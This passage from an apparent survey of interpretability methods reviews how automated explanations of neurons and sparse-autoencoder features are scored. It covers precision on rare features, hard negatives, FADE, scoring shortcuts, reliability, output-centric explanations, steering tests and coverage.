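Only 90 of the 585 accepted passages activate the feature, so the precision is about 15%. In general, with a base rate π, a recall R and a false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Most learned features are rarer than this. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical feature is active on less than 0.1% of the text they used. At a rate of 0.1%, the same judge's precision would be below 2%.

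Ordinary accuracy on natural text doesn't reveal the problem either. The judge in the table is right 95% of the time, but one that rejected every passage would be right 99% of the time. For this reason, some papers, such as *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example, F1 is 0.26.

A balanced test is also usually too small to measure the low false-positive rates needed for rare features. For a feature active in 1% of passages, a precision of 50% requires a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 random negatives could still plausibly have a false-positive rate of 3%, which would give a precision of 23%.

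### Harder negatives

Testing an explanation on negatives that resemble the activating text can reveal false positives without reading millions of passages. In a detection test, EleutherAI used as negatives passages that strongly activate a feature's ten nearest neighbours, the learned features with the most similar output vectors. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, fell from over 80% to about chance. The explanations were too general to distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

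That result probably overstates the problem. Similar features are often active on the same passages, and EleutherAI didn't remove the overlaps, so some of the "negatives" may have activated the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by accepting a passage as a hard negative only if the neighbour is active and the feature being explained is not. It reports results for random and hard negatives separately.

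Features can also be neighbours because they are active on much the same text, regardless of their output vectors. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) uses such features to build pairs of one positive and one negative passage, and counts how often the judge rates the positive passage higher. It also proposes dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation, which would be 101 for "plural nouns".

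Adversarial negatives are a stricter test because they are selected or written to fit the explanation while leaving the feature inactive. EleutherAI suggests making them from activating passages, for example by replacing the activating word with a synonym or changing the words around it. Counterexamples sometimes also occur naturally. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, one feature's explanation, about the verb "search" and its variants, received perfect scores, but one of the feature's own activating passages contains another "Search" on which it is inactive.

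Accuracy on hard negatives does not estimate accuracy on natural text. In the table of three explanations, "stop" scores 50% against other passages with "stop", which is no better than guessing. But one in ten passages with "stop" activates the neuron, compared with one in 1,000 passages overall. Random negatives measure how well an explanation identifies the general kind of text that activates the neuron, while hard negatives measure how well it distinguishes activating passages from similar ones that don't activate it.

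### Testing the highest-scoring explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of test to the OpenAI data in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. OpenAI had taken a score that high as a sign that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covers most of what the neuron responds to strongly.

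Huang and colleagues' observational mode treats each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits it and on nothing else. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To look for missed activations, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each one fits the explanation. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

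The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. So the explanations were informative, but over a third of the text that fitted them did not activate the neuron, and they missed half of the text that did. One neuron was explained as activating on reflexive pronouns, but it activated on "themselves" and not on "herself". Another was explained as activating on four-digit years, but it activated on "1959" and not on "2003".

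Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. This makes the recall figure strict, since the explainer had seen only the strongest activations. It also makes the precision figure generous, because a prediction counted as correct even if the neuron activated very weakly. However, each of the 20 phrases had equal weight, so a rare word that fitted the explanation counted as much as a common one.

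Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All of them had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely, but within it a higher score did not indicate a better explanation. Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch by the same arithmetic as in the "stop" example. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "2000 and 2001", five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the error will rarely lower the score.

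They also tested whether several neurons together fit an explanation better than one neuron does. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of up to 16 neurons with similar explanations. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the classifier's success at that size came from having more neurons.

The intervention mode tests a stronger claim, that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept in the explanation. Huang and colleagues illustrate the test with the prompt "The year after Y is". They run the model with Y set to 2000 and record the activation of a neuron that is supposed to represent years. They then run it with Y set to 2023 while holding the neuron at the recorded activation. If the claim is right, the model's answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

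The tasks included converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capital cities. Huang and colleagues grouped explanations about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which cover about 80,000 neurons. They changed between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer, starting with those that had the highest-scoring explanations that fitted the concept. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as changing the same number of random neurons, and only the explanations about numbers did better. Neurons chosen because their activations followed the relevant tokens had much larger effects on every task, so the layers contained neurons that mattered, but the explanations had mostly failed to identify them.

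The intervention results don't show that the explanations were wrong about what activates the neurons. OpenAI gave its explainer no evidence about the neurons' effects on the output, and it warns that the explanations only describe a correlation. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way, which limits how well any explanation of one neuron could do on this test.

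Ambiguous wording is part of the difficulty. More than 30% of the OpenAI explanations contain the phrase "related to", and others take the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", where Huang and colleagues ask whether question marks are included. A judge has to interpret such phrases before it can predict activations, so the score depends on its interpretation as well as on the explanation.

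### Which measures notice a wrong explanation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the measures used to score explanations. They represent a unit as a list of its activations on each input, and an explanation as a list of labels, 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. Most published scores can then be written as a formula that compares the two lists. A sound formula should give a lower score when errors are added to a correct list of labels.

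Oikarinen and colleagues altered the lists in two ways. The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 to a 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the list has about twice as many 1s, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units on both tests. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

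Five of the 18 measures passed. The percentages below show how often the score dropped for real units.

| Measure | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
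| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It always ranks explanations in the same order as F1.

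Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For a feature that is active on 0.1% of inputs, doubling the positive labels of a perfect explanation makes half of the predicted activations wrong, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and the correlation to about 0.71. But the extra labels affect only 0.1% of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy falls by 0.0005, too little to pass. When concepts are present in more than 10% of inputs, the extra labels noticeably lower every measure except recall.

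Correlation passes when inputs are sampled uniformly but fails with top-and-random sampling, so the weakness of OpenAI's simulation score comes from its choice of passages. Detection with random negatives is a form of balanced accuracy, and embedding scoring is an AUC. Both are therefore likely to favour broad explanations of rare features.

Scores based on generated text have the opposite bias. If a language model writes "don't stop" sentences from the narrow explanation, all of them will activate the feature, and the test won't reveal that the explanation omits "won't stop". Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining such a test with one that measures recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did.

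Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Removing labels at random is a crude model of how explanations go wrong, although adding the labels of a real broader category, instead of random ones, gave essentially the same results. In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each formula ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones, using units with known functions, such as the outputs of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1, so a measure that fails a sanity check can still help distinguish a right explanation from an unrelated one.

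### Four measures in place of one

*FADE* (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation), by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), combines tests that have different weaknesses. It has four measures, each from 0 to 1.

Clarity uses generated text, much as Kopf and colleagues' test of PRISM does. The score is |2A − 1|, where A is the probability that a passage written to fit the explanation activates the feature more than a random natural passage does. A score of 0 means no separation between the two kinds of passage, and 1 means complete separation. PRISM's best-of-five result of 0.85 for GPT-2 XL would convert to a clarity of 0.70.

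Responsiveness applies this formula to natural text. The researchers choose passages from the top and lower parts of the feature's activation range, and a judge rates each passage as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. They discard the partial cases and compare the feature's activations on the other two groups.

Purity uses the same ratings and measures whether strong activations are specific to the concept. With the passages ranked from the most to the least activating, it is the average precision

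AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) p_j

where p_j and r_j are the precision and recall if one counts only the passages above the j-th threshold as active. In this formula the activation serves as the prediction and the concept as the truth, the reverse of the arrangement in Huang and colleagues' test. An unrelated passage near the top of the ranking lowers the score.

Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the subject model write more about the concept, so it concerns effects on the output.

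Together, the first three measures can detect both errors in the "stop" example. A language model given only the broad explanation, "stop", will write about bus stops and full stops, which don't activate the feature, so clarity falls. The narrow explanation has high clarity, but the strongly activating passages with "won't stop" don't fit it, so purity falls. Puri and colleagues found a real case of an overly broad explanation. The explanation "belt", for a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt", had high responsiveness and purity but low clarity.

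Puri and colleagues also applied FADE to the Llama explanations of Choi and colleagues. Many explanations with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. Puri and colleagues suspect this is because the explainer was trained on explanations selected for their simulation scores. Their own explanations of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) have since used FADE for all their evaluations in *Circuit Insights*.

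FADE still depends on the judge. Puri and colleagues compared the ratings of their usual judge, GPT-4o mini, with those of the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated 243,233 passages as not expressing the concept, and GPT-4o mini gave the same rating to 93% of them. The other 7% come to about 16,000 passages, nearly as many as the 19,716 that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing the concept. Some of the 16,000 will have received the partial rating, which FADE discards. The rest count as examples of the concept, and for a rare concept they could be a large share of the examples.

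### Scores without an explanation

A judge might also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. Within each test, the non-activating passages all have the same number of marked tokens. This number averages 3.6 across the tests, whereas activating passages have about 1.9 marked tokens. A rule that is given the number for the non-activating passages, and accepts any passage with a different number, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that judged the same tests with the explanation reached 0.838.

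A token's position can also reveal the correct answer. Neuronpedia cuts most of its activating passages so that the token with the strongest activation is in the middle. Predicting an activation of 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. EleutherAI's current software marks the same position in every negative fuzzing example, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978.

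Judges show little sign of exploiting the marks. When Chen gave positive and negative passages matching marks, one language model judge's score stayed about the same. Explanations also help when the shortcuts are absent. On passages cut at random places, a commercial scoring model had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given explanations shuffled between features. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score a rule can reach on the same items without the explanation.

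### How much a feature's score varies

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far a feature's score changes when researchers repeat the procedure with one thing altered. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Above 0.75 is good and below 0.5 is poor. These are the results for learned features of Pythia-160M, a small language model:

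| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was poor in every row, even when only the wording of the explanation changed. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, however, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. The two studies used different models and procedures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but fuzzing is a risky choice as the only score.

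Changing the collection of text can alter a feature's score for good reasons, since a feature for programming code will look different on Wikipedia. A new random draw from the same collection should not change it much. But with simulation, detection and purity, the ten or twenty highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores varied much less. For example, mean detection scores on four collections of text ranged from 0.655 to 0.688.

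An average over a few hundred features can be fairly stable even when the individual scores are mostly noise. A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring features will keep many that scored well by chance on one sample of passages, and their average will probably fall when somebody tests the same explanations on new passages.

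## Explaining and testing what a feature does to the output

An explanation can predict a feature's activations well without correctly describing the feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example from layer 19 of Google's Gemma-2 2B. One feature there is most active on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", according to their blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. An explainer described it from its activating passages as "References to political events and milestones". But its output vector favours the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The feature is active on events and promotes words for periods of time, as in "election year" or "inauguration day", so amplifying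 it would probably produce more words for time rather than more text about politics.

### Two ways to find the promoted tokens

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two methods that give the explainer evidence of how a feature affects the output. The first, VocabProj, normalises the feature's output vector, projects it onto the vocabulary and gives GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. It requires no input text and no runs of the subject model.

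The second method, TokenChange, measures an effect. The researchers run the model on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens and record the logits at every position. They then repeat the run with the feature's activation held at a high value m. For each vocabulary token t, they calculate

Δ(t) = average over all positions of [logit of t with the feature amplified − logit of t without]

and give the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal. Unlike the projection, TokenChange includes what the later layers do, although it averages over random text, most of which would not normally activate the feature.

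Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that running VocabProj on all the MLP neurons in Gemma-2 2B takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, about 140 times fewer than recording activations on 25,000 passages of 128 tokens. Their estimate for TokenChange is lower still, at 9.9 × 10¹³, but it appears to omit most of the work. By their rule of thumb, one run over the 32 excerpts takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations, so the estimate covers only about eight runs. The model has about 240,000 MLP neurons, and each needs its own run with that neuron amplified. Recording activations covers all the neurons in one pass, so for a whole model TokenChange would probably take more computation than collecting activating passages.

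They also combine these methods with activating passages in two ways. The raw ensemble puts the passages and the token lists into one prompt. The joined ensemble places the separately written explanations one after another. Having a language model merge the separate explanations into a single summary gave worse results.

### Testing both sides of an explanation

In the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses an explanation to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The researchers take the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The explanation passes if the average for the first five sentences is higher than the average for the other five.

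The pass rate expected by chance on this test depends on the type of feature. A neuron's activation is hardly ever exactly zero, so a random explanation should pass about half the time. A learned feature's activation is zero on most text, so a wrong explanation usually produces two averages of zero, which counts as a failure. A pass rate of 50% is therefore poor for neurons but much better than chance for learned features.

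In the output-based test, the researchers hold the feature at each of four activation values while the subject model continues three short openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. This produces 12 texts. They do the same with two other features chosen at random, and a language model judge picks which of the three sets best matches the explanation of the original feature. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

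The four activation values are a free choice. With a low value the text hardly changes, and with a very high one the model produces nonsense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore set the values separately for each feature, so that steering changes the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which Paulo and colleagues calculate as

KL = Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)]

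where p(t) is the probability of token t in an ordinary run and q(t) is its probability with steering. If steering raises one token from 10% to 42% and lowers all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.25. Raising it to 57% gives about 0.5.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used KL divergence targets of 0.25 and 0.5, each with a positive and a negative activation. When they tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma features, the results were similar but the texts degenerated further. Fixing the KL divergence makes features easier to compare, but real text may never activate a feature as strongly as the target requires. The learned features in the study can't have negative activations in normal use, so half of their steered texts come from activations that only occur under steering.

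### Results by method and type of feature

The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed the input-based test, then the percentage that passed the output-based test. The first three columns cover learned features, and the last covers MLP neurons.

| Evidence given to the explainer | Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | Gemma-2 2B, MLP | Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
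|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Raw ensemble of all three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Joined ensemble of all three | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

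The difference between the two tests is clearest for neurons. Explanations written from activating passages passed the output-based test only 36.9% of the time, barely above chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested explanations that Choi and colleagues had selected from many attempts for their simulation scores. These had the highest pass rate on the input-based test, 89.8%, but passed the output-based test only 39.0% of the time. Selecting explanations that better predicted activations had barely improved their descriptions of the neurons' effects. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that changing neurons with high-scoring explanations usually affected the model's answers no more than changing random neurons.

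On the output-based test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj beat activating passages in four of seven groups of features and TokenChange did so in six, sometimes by less than the margin of error. These results don't fully support their conclusion that both methods do better for every model and type of feature. For Llama's residual stream features, VocabProj scored more than seven points lower than activating passages. For GPT-2 small's residual stream features, all three methods scored between 42.8% and 44.1%. TokenChange also did not consistently beat VocabProj, so measuring a feature's effect did not reliably produce better explanations than reading it from the weights.

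The ensembles are a safer choice for learned features. For Gemma's residual stream features, the raw ensemble scores about 10 points higher than activating passages on the input-based test and 16 points higher on the output-based test. Some of this gain may come from the form of the explanations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer explanation gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include an activating word, while a concise one is easier to match with steered text. The ensemble also used a different prompt from the Neuronpedia explanations it was compared with, so the extra evidence may not account for the whole gain. For neurons, neither ensemble beat VocabProj alone on the output-based test.

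Output-based scores also depend on where the feature is in the model. For Gemma, the best scores are about 67% in the residual stream and 50% in the MLP layers, possibly because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes it harder to steer with. VocabProj does worst in early layers. In GPT-2 small, no method got above 41% for learned features in the MLP layers.

Human ratings broadly agree with the automated tests. Six graduate students rated explanations of 100 Gemma features, and they rated the raw ensemble highest both for describing what activates a feature and for describing its effect on the output. Explanations based on activating passages did better than VocabProj's at describing what activates a feature. VocabProj's did better at describing effects, but by less than expected, possibly because the students found small changes across several steered texts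 hard to notice.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only explanations that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two explanations | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller account | 23% |
| The output explanation is a more general version of the other | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

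The feature for events and periods of time belongs in the second group. So does a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

Output vectors can also help with features that have no known activating passages. A pipeline that relies on passages would leave these features unexplained. In some of the Gemma autoencoders, up to 29% of the learned features are "dead", meaning inactive on all the text in the collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and built 1,600 prompts for each, using the tokens and explanations from their two methods. At least one prompt activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9.1% of the MLP ones. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was only the marker that opens a text, followed by a single token. One success in 1,600 attempts is weak evidence that an explanation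 is right, but it shows that the feature can be active.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues score an explanation z by how much more likely it becomes after a language model reads steered text:

S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

The scoring model reads a short text and a statement that the text "contains an amplified amount of" something, and p is the probability it gives to z as the ending of that statement. Suppose z is "reputation", and its probability is 0.1% after ordinary text and 0.8% after steered text. This pair contributes ln 8, or about 2.1, to the average. If steering doesn't change the probability, the pair contributes zero.

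For each feature, Paulo and colleagues collect 40 passages that activate it, from weakly to strongly, and cut each one off at the first active token. They give the explainer ten of these passages, along with the tokens whose probabilities rise most when they steer the model by adding to the feature's activation. The subject model then continues the other 30 for up to eight tokens, once with steering and once without. These prompts come from places where the feature is naturally active, unlike the openings that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, so the test is closer to the feature's ordinary use.

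Explaining a feature by its effect on the output helps most when the effect is simpler than the cause. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, amplifying one learned feature makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature's activation-based explanation had a detection score of 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The feature is active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, but to use that pattern, a judge would have to predict the model's next word from each passage, which is much harder than recognising a topic. Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to grow as subject models become more capable, because the computation leading up to a feature may become too complex to describe even if its effect stays simple.

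In the same layer, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The two scores are for different explanations, one written from passages and the other from the effects of steering. The correlation is too weak for a low fuzzing score to reliably predict a high intervention score, but many features that an activation-based pipeline would set aside have effects that can be described.

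Explanations scored higher when matched with their own features than when shuffled, and the features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a random one. But intervention scores were low throughout the early layers, so the method recovers few features there. Paulo and colleagues also left out features that were active on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens. They warn that a strong enough intervention is trivial to explain because it can force the model to produce the same output whatever the prompt, so they compare scores only at a fixed KL divergence.

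### Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence

Practical tools often show the explainer both the text that activates a feature and the tokens the feature promotes. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a prompt modelled on one Anthropic used, gives the explainer the 24 tokens around each strong activation, the most activating token and the ten tokens with the highest logits. EleutherAI has also computed the promoted tokens from a feature's output vector and asked the explainer to list them before writing its explanation.

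Neuronpedia illustrates the benefit of including logits in the explainer's prompt with a transcoder feature in layer 21 of a Gemma model. An explainer given only activations described the feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. With the logits in the prompt, the explainer identified all the top tokens as cities and produced the explanation "cities".

The new explanation is shorter, but someone who reads "cities" can't tell whether the feature is active on the names of cities or makes them more likely to come next. An activation-based test would check the explanation against what activates the feature, and could give it a low score even if it correctly describes the feature's effect. Neuronpedia partly addresses this with explanations of the form "Say [token or pattern]", which it uses when a feature clearly predicts the next token.

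Logits can also be uninformative. For one feature in layer 5 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the logits given to an explainer using Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* were "is" and word fragments in several scripts. The explainer's published reasoning includes a remark that relying on the logits might be misleading, followed by a long search for a pattern in activating tokens such as "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG". One would expect uninformative logits in such an early layer.

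A more flexible approach lets the explainer choose its own experiments. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 can look up a feature's promoted tokens, steer the subject model, score an explanation and revise it. This lets the agent check whether a promising list of tokens reflects a real effect before including the list in the explanation.

### Separate explanations for input and output

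Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, keep the two sides apart from beginning to end. ADAG explains circuits, which are sets of features that together contributed to a particular output. It starts with two measurements for each neuron in the circuit. If the neuron's activation is a, then

input attribution from token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = a · ∂(logit of j)/∂a

where xᵢ is the vector for input token i. If a is 2 and the logit of "Austin" rises by 0.6 for each unit of a, the neuron's contribution to "Austin" is 1.2. The calculation uses the activation the neuron really had, so nobody has to choose a steering strength. However, it treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers, which makes the result an approximation to what an intervention would show.

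These measurements also cover more than a list of top activating tokens and a vocabulary projection, which describe a feature only at the token where it is active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

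ADAG groups neurons with similar measurements and writes two explanations for each group. For the input side, it uses the explainer and simulator that Choi and colleagues trained. For the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes an explanation from the prompts, the model's five most likely next tokens for each prompt, and the group's contribution to each token. A second call receives the explanation without the contributions and predicts them. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured contributions. This tests claims about words the model might have produced, even if they appear nowhere in the text.

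Arora and colleagues compared these explanations with those of a human expert for eight groups of neurons involved in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. On the input side, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert. On the output side, the language model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The language model had an advantage because it made 20 attempts per group and the highest-scoring one was used.

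Steering supported several of the explanations. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups one at a time had little effect on the top answers.

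The labels were less reliable in a second experiment, which used a prompt that sometimes leads the model to recommend taking several leftover pills at once. Without steering, 28% of the model's replies gave harmful advice.

| Label of the group | Harmful replies, group switched off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
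| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label is broadly right about the effect, although switching the group off also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. "Medication safety deflection" suggests a similar role, but switching that group off eliminated the harmful replies, while switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. These mismatches probably arose because ADAG measured each group's contribution only to the first token of the reply, whereas the harm depends on the rest of the reply. An explanation can correctly describe the immediate effect and still poorly predict the behaviour of the whole model.

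### Do higher scores go with better steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering, as they should be if good explanations identify useful controls. They used 90 sparse autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured interpretability with detection scoring.

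To measure steering, they took 100 explained features from each autoencoder and added each feature's output vector to the residual stream at six strengths. They chose the best strength using five instructions and tested it on five others. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for containing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F), and the steering score is the harmonic mean:

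3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A feature therefore scores zero if it fills a reply with the concept but makes the text incoherent, or if it leaves the reply fluent but unchanged.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair of autoencoders, 0 when agreements and disagreements balance, and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The coefficient was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 features active per token, and disappeared among the least sparse ones.

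They then looked for features that are especially good for steering. For each feature, they measured how much amplifying it changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and favoured those with the largest changes in either direction. Average steering scores rose by a factor of about two or more, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B. But the rank correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

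Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the features that matter for control. The comparison is indirect, because they took the new steering scores from selected features but kept each autoencoder's original interpretability score. They also compared whole autoencoders, so neither coefficient shows whether a feature with a better explanation steers better than others in the same autoencoder.

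## What coverage measures and how selection changes an average

Wang and colleagues roughly doubled their average steering scores by testing different features, without changing any feature. Average explanation scores can rise in the same way when researchers drop the features with poor explanations, so readers need to know the coverage too. But papers measure coverage against different wholes, so two figures called "coverage" may not be comparable:

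| The whole | What counts as covered |
|---|---|
| All the features in a model | The feature has an explanation |
| All the features in a model | The feature's explanation reaches a chosen score |
| One feature's activations | The explanation fits the text that causes them |
| The model's predictions | The parts that researchers have identified account for the prediction |

### Explained and well-explained features

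OpenAI's explanations cover all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL if any explanation counts, but only about 0.3% if it must score at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues report a higher count, roughly 1,700 neurons, which is still less than 0.6%.

These percentages count every neuron equally. OpenAI describes most of its well-explained neurons as not very interesting, and reports that GPT-4 did not produce good explanations for many neurons that the researchers found interesting.

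Coverage can also be hard to calculate from large published totals. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Dividing the second number by the first would give coverage only if each explanation was for a different one of those neurons.

### Explanations that hold on new text

Reaching a pass mark is stronger evidence for an explanation when the test uses text that wasn't used to write the explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied this rule to explanations of single weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two of their four models are weight-sparse, meaning that training forced nearly all the weights to zero.

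For each non-zero weight, they set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate explanations, each with a short Python test that is true or false at every token. To score a candidate, they removed the weight everywhere except where its test is true, and measured the recovery, the share of the lost performance that came back. They also did the opposite, restoring the weight only where the test is false, and called the result the inverse. The score is

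min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

and a weight passes at 0.75 or above. One weight in a model of Python code has the explanation "import or from keywords". Restoring it on those two words brought back all the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else brought back none, so it scores 1.

An explanation that is true everywhere would also have perfect recovery, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any test that is true at more than half of the tokens. They call this share "coverage" too, but it measures how broad an explanation is. A test that is true at a random 40% of tokens should score about 0.4, so random tests score well below the pass mark on average.

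The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score on ten new samples reached the pass mark and was reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

| Model | Text used to write the explanation | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
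| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

One in eight Pythia weights seems to have a good explanation on the original text, but only one in 250 does on ten new samples. The sparse models' pass rates fall to about 40% and 45% of their original values, while the dense models' rates fall further, to about 11% and 3%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which is higher than the 9.6 to 15.0% that passed the strictest test.

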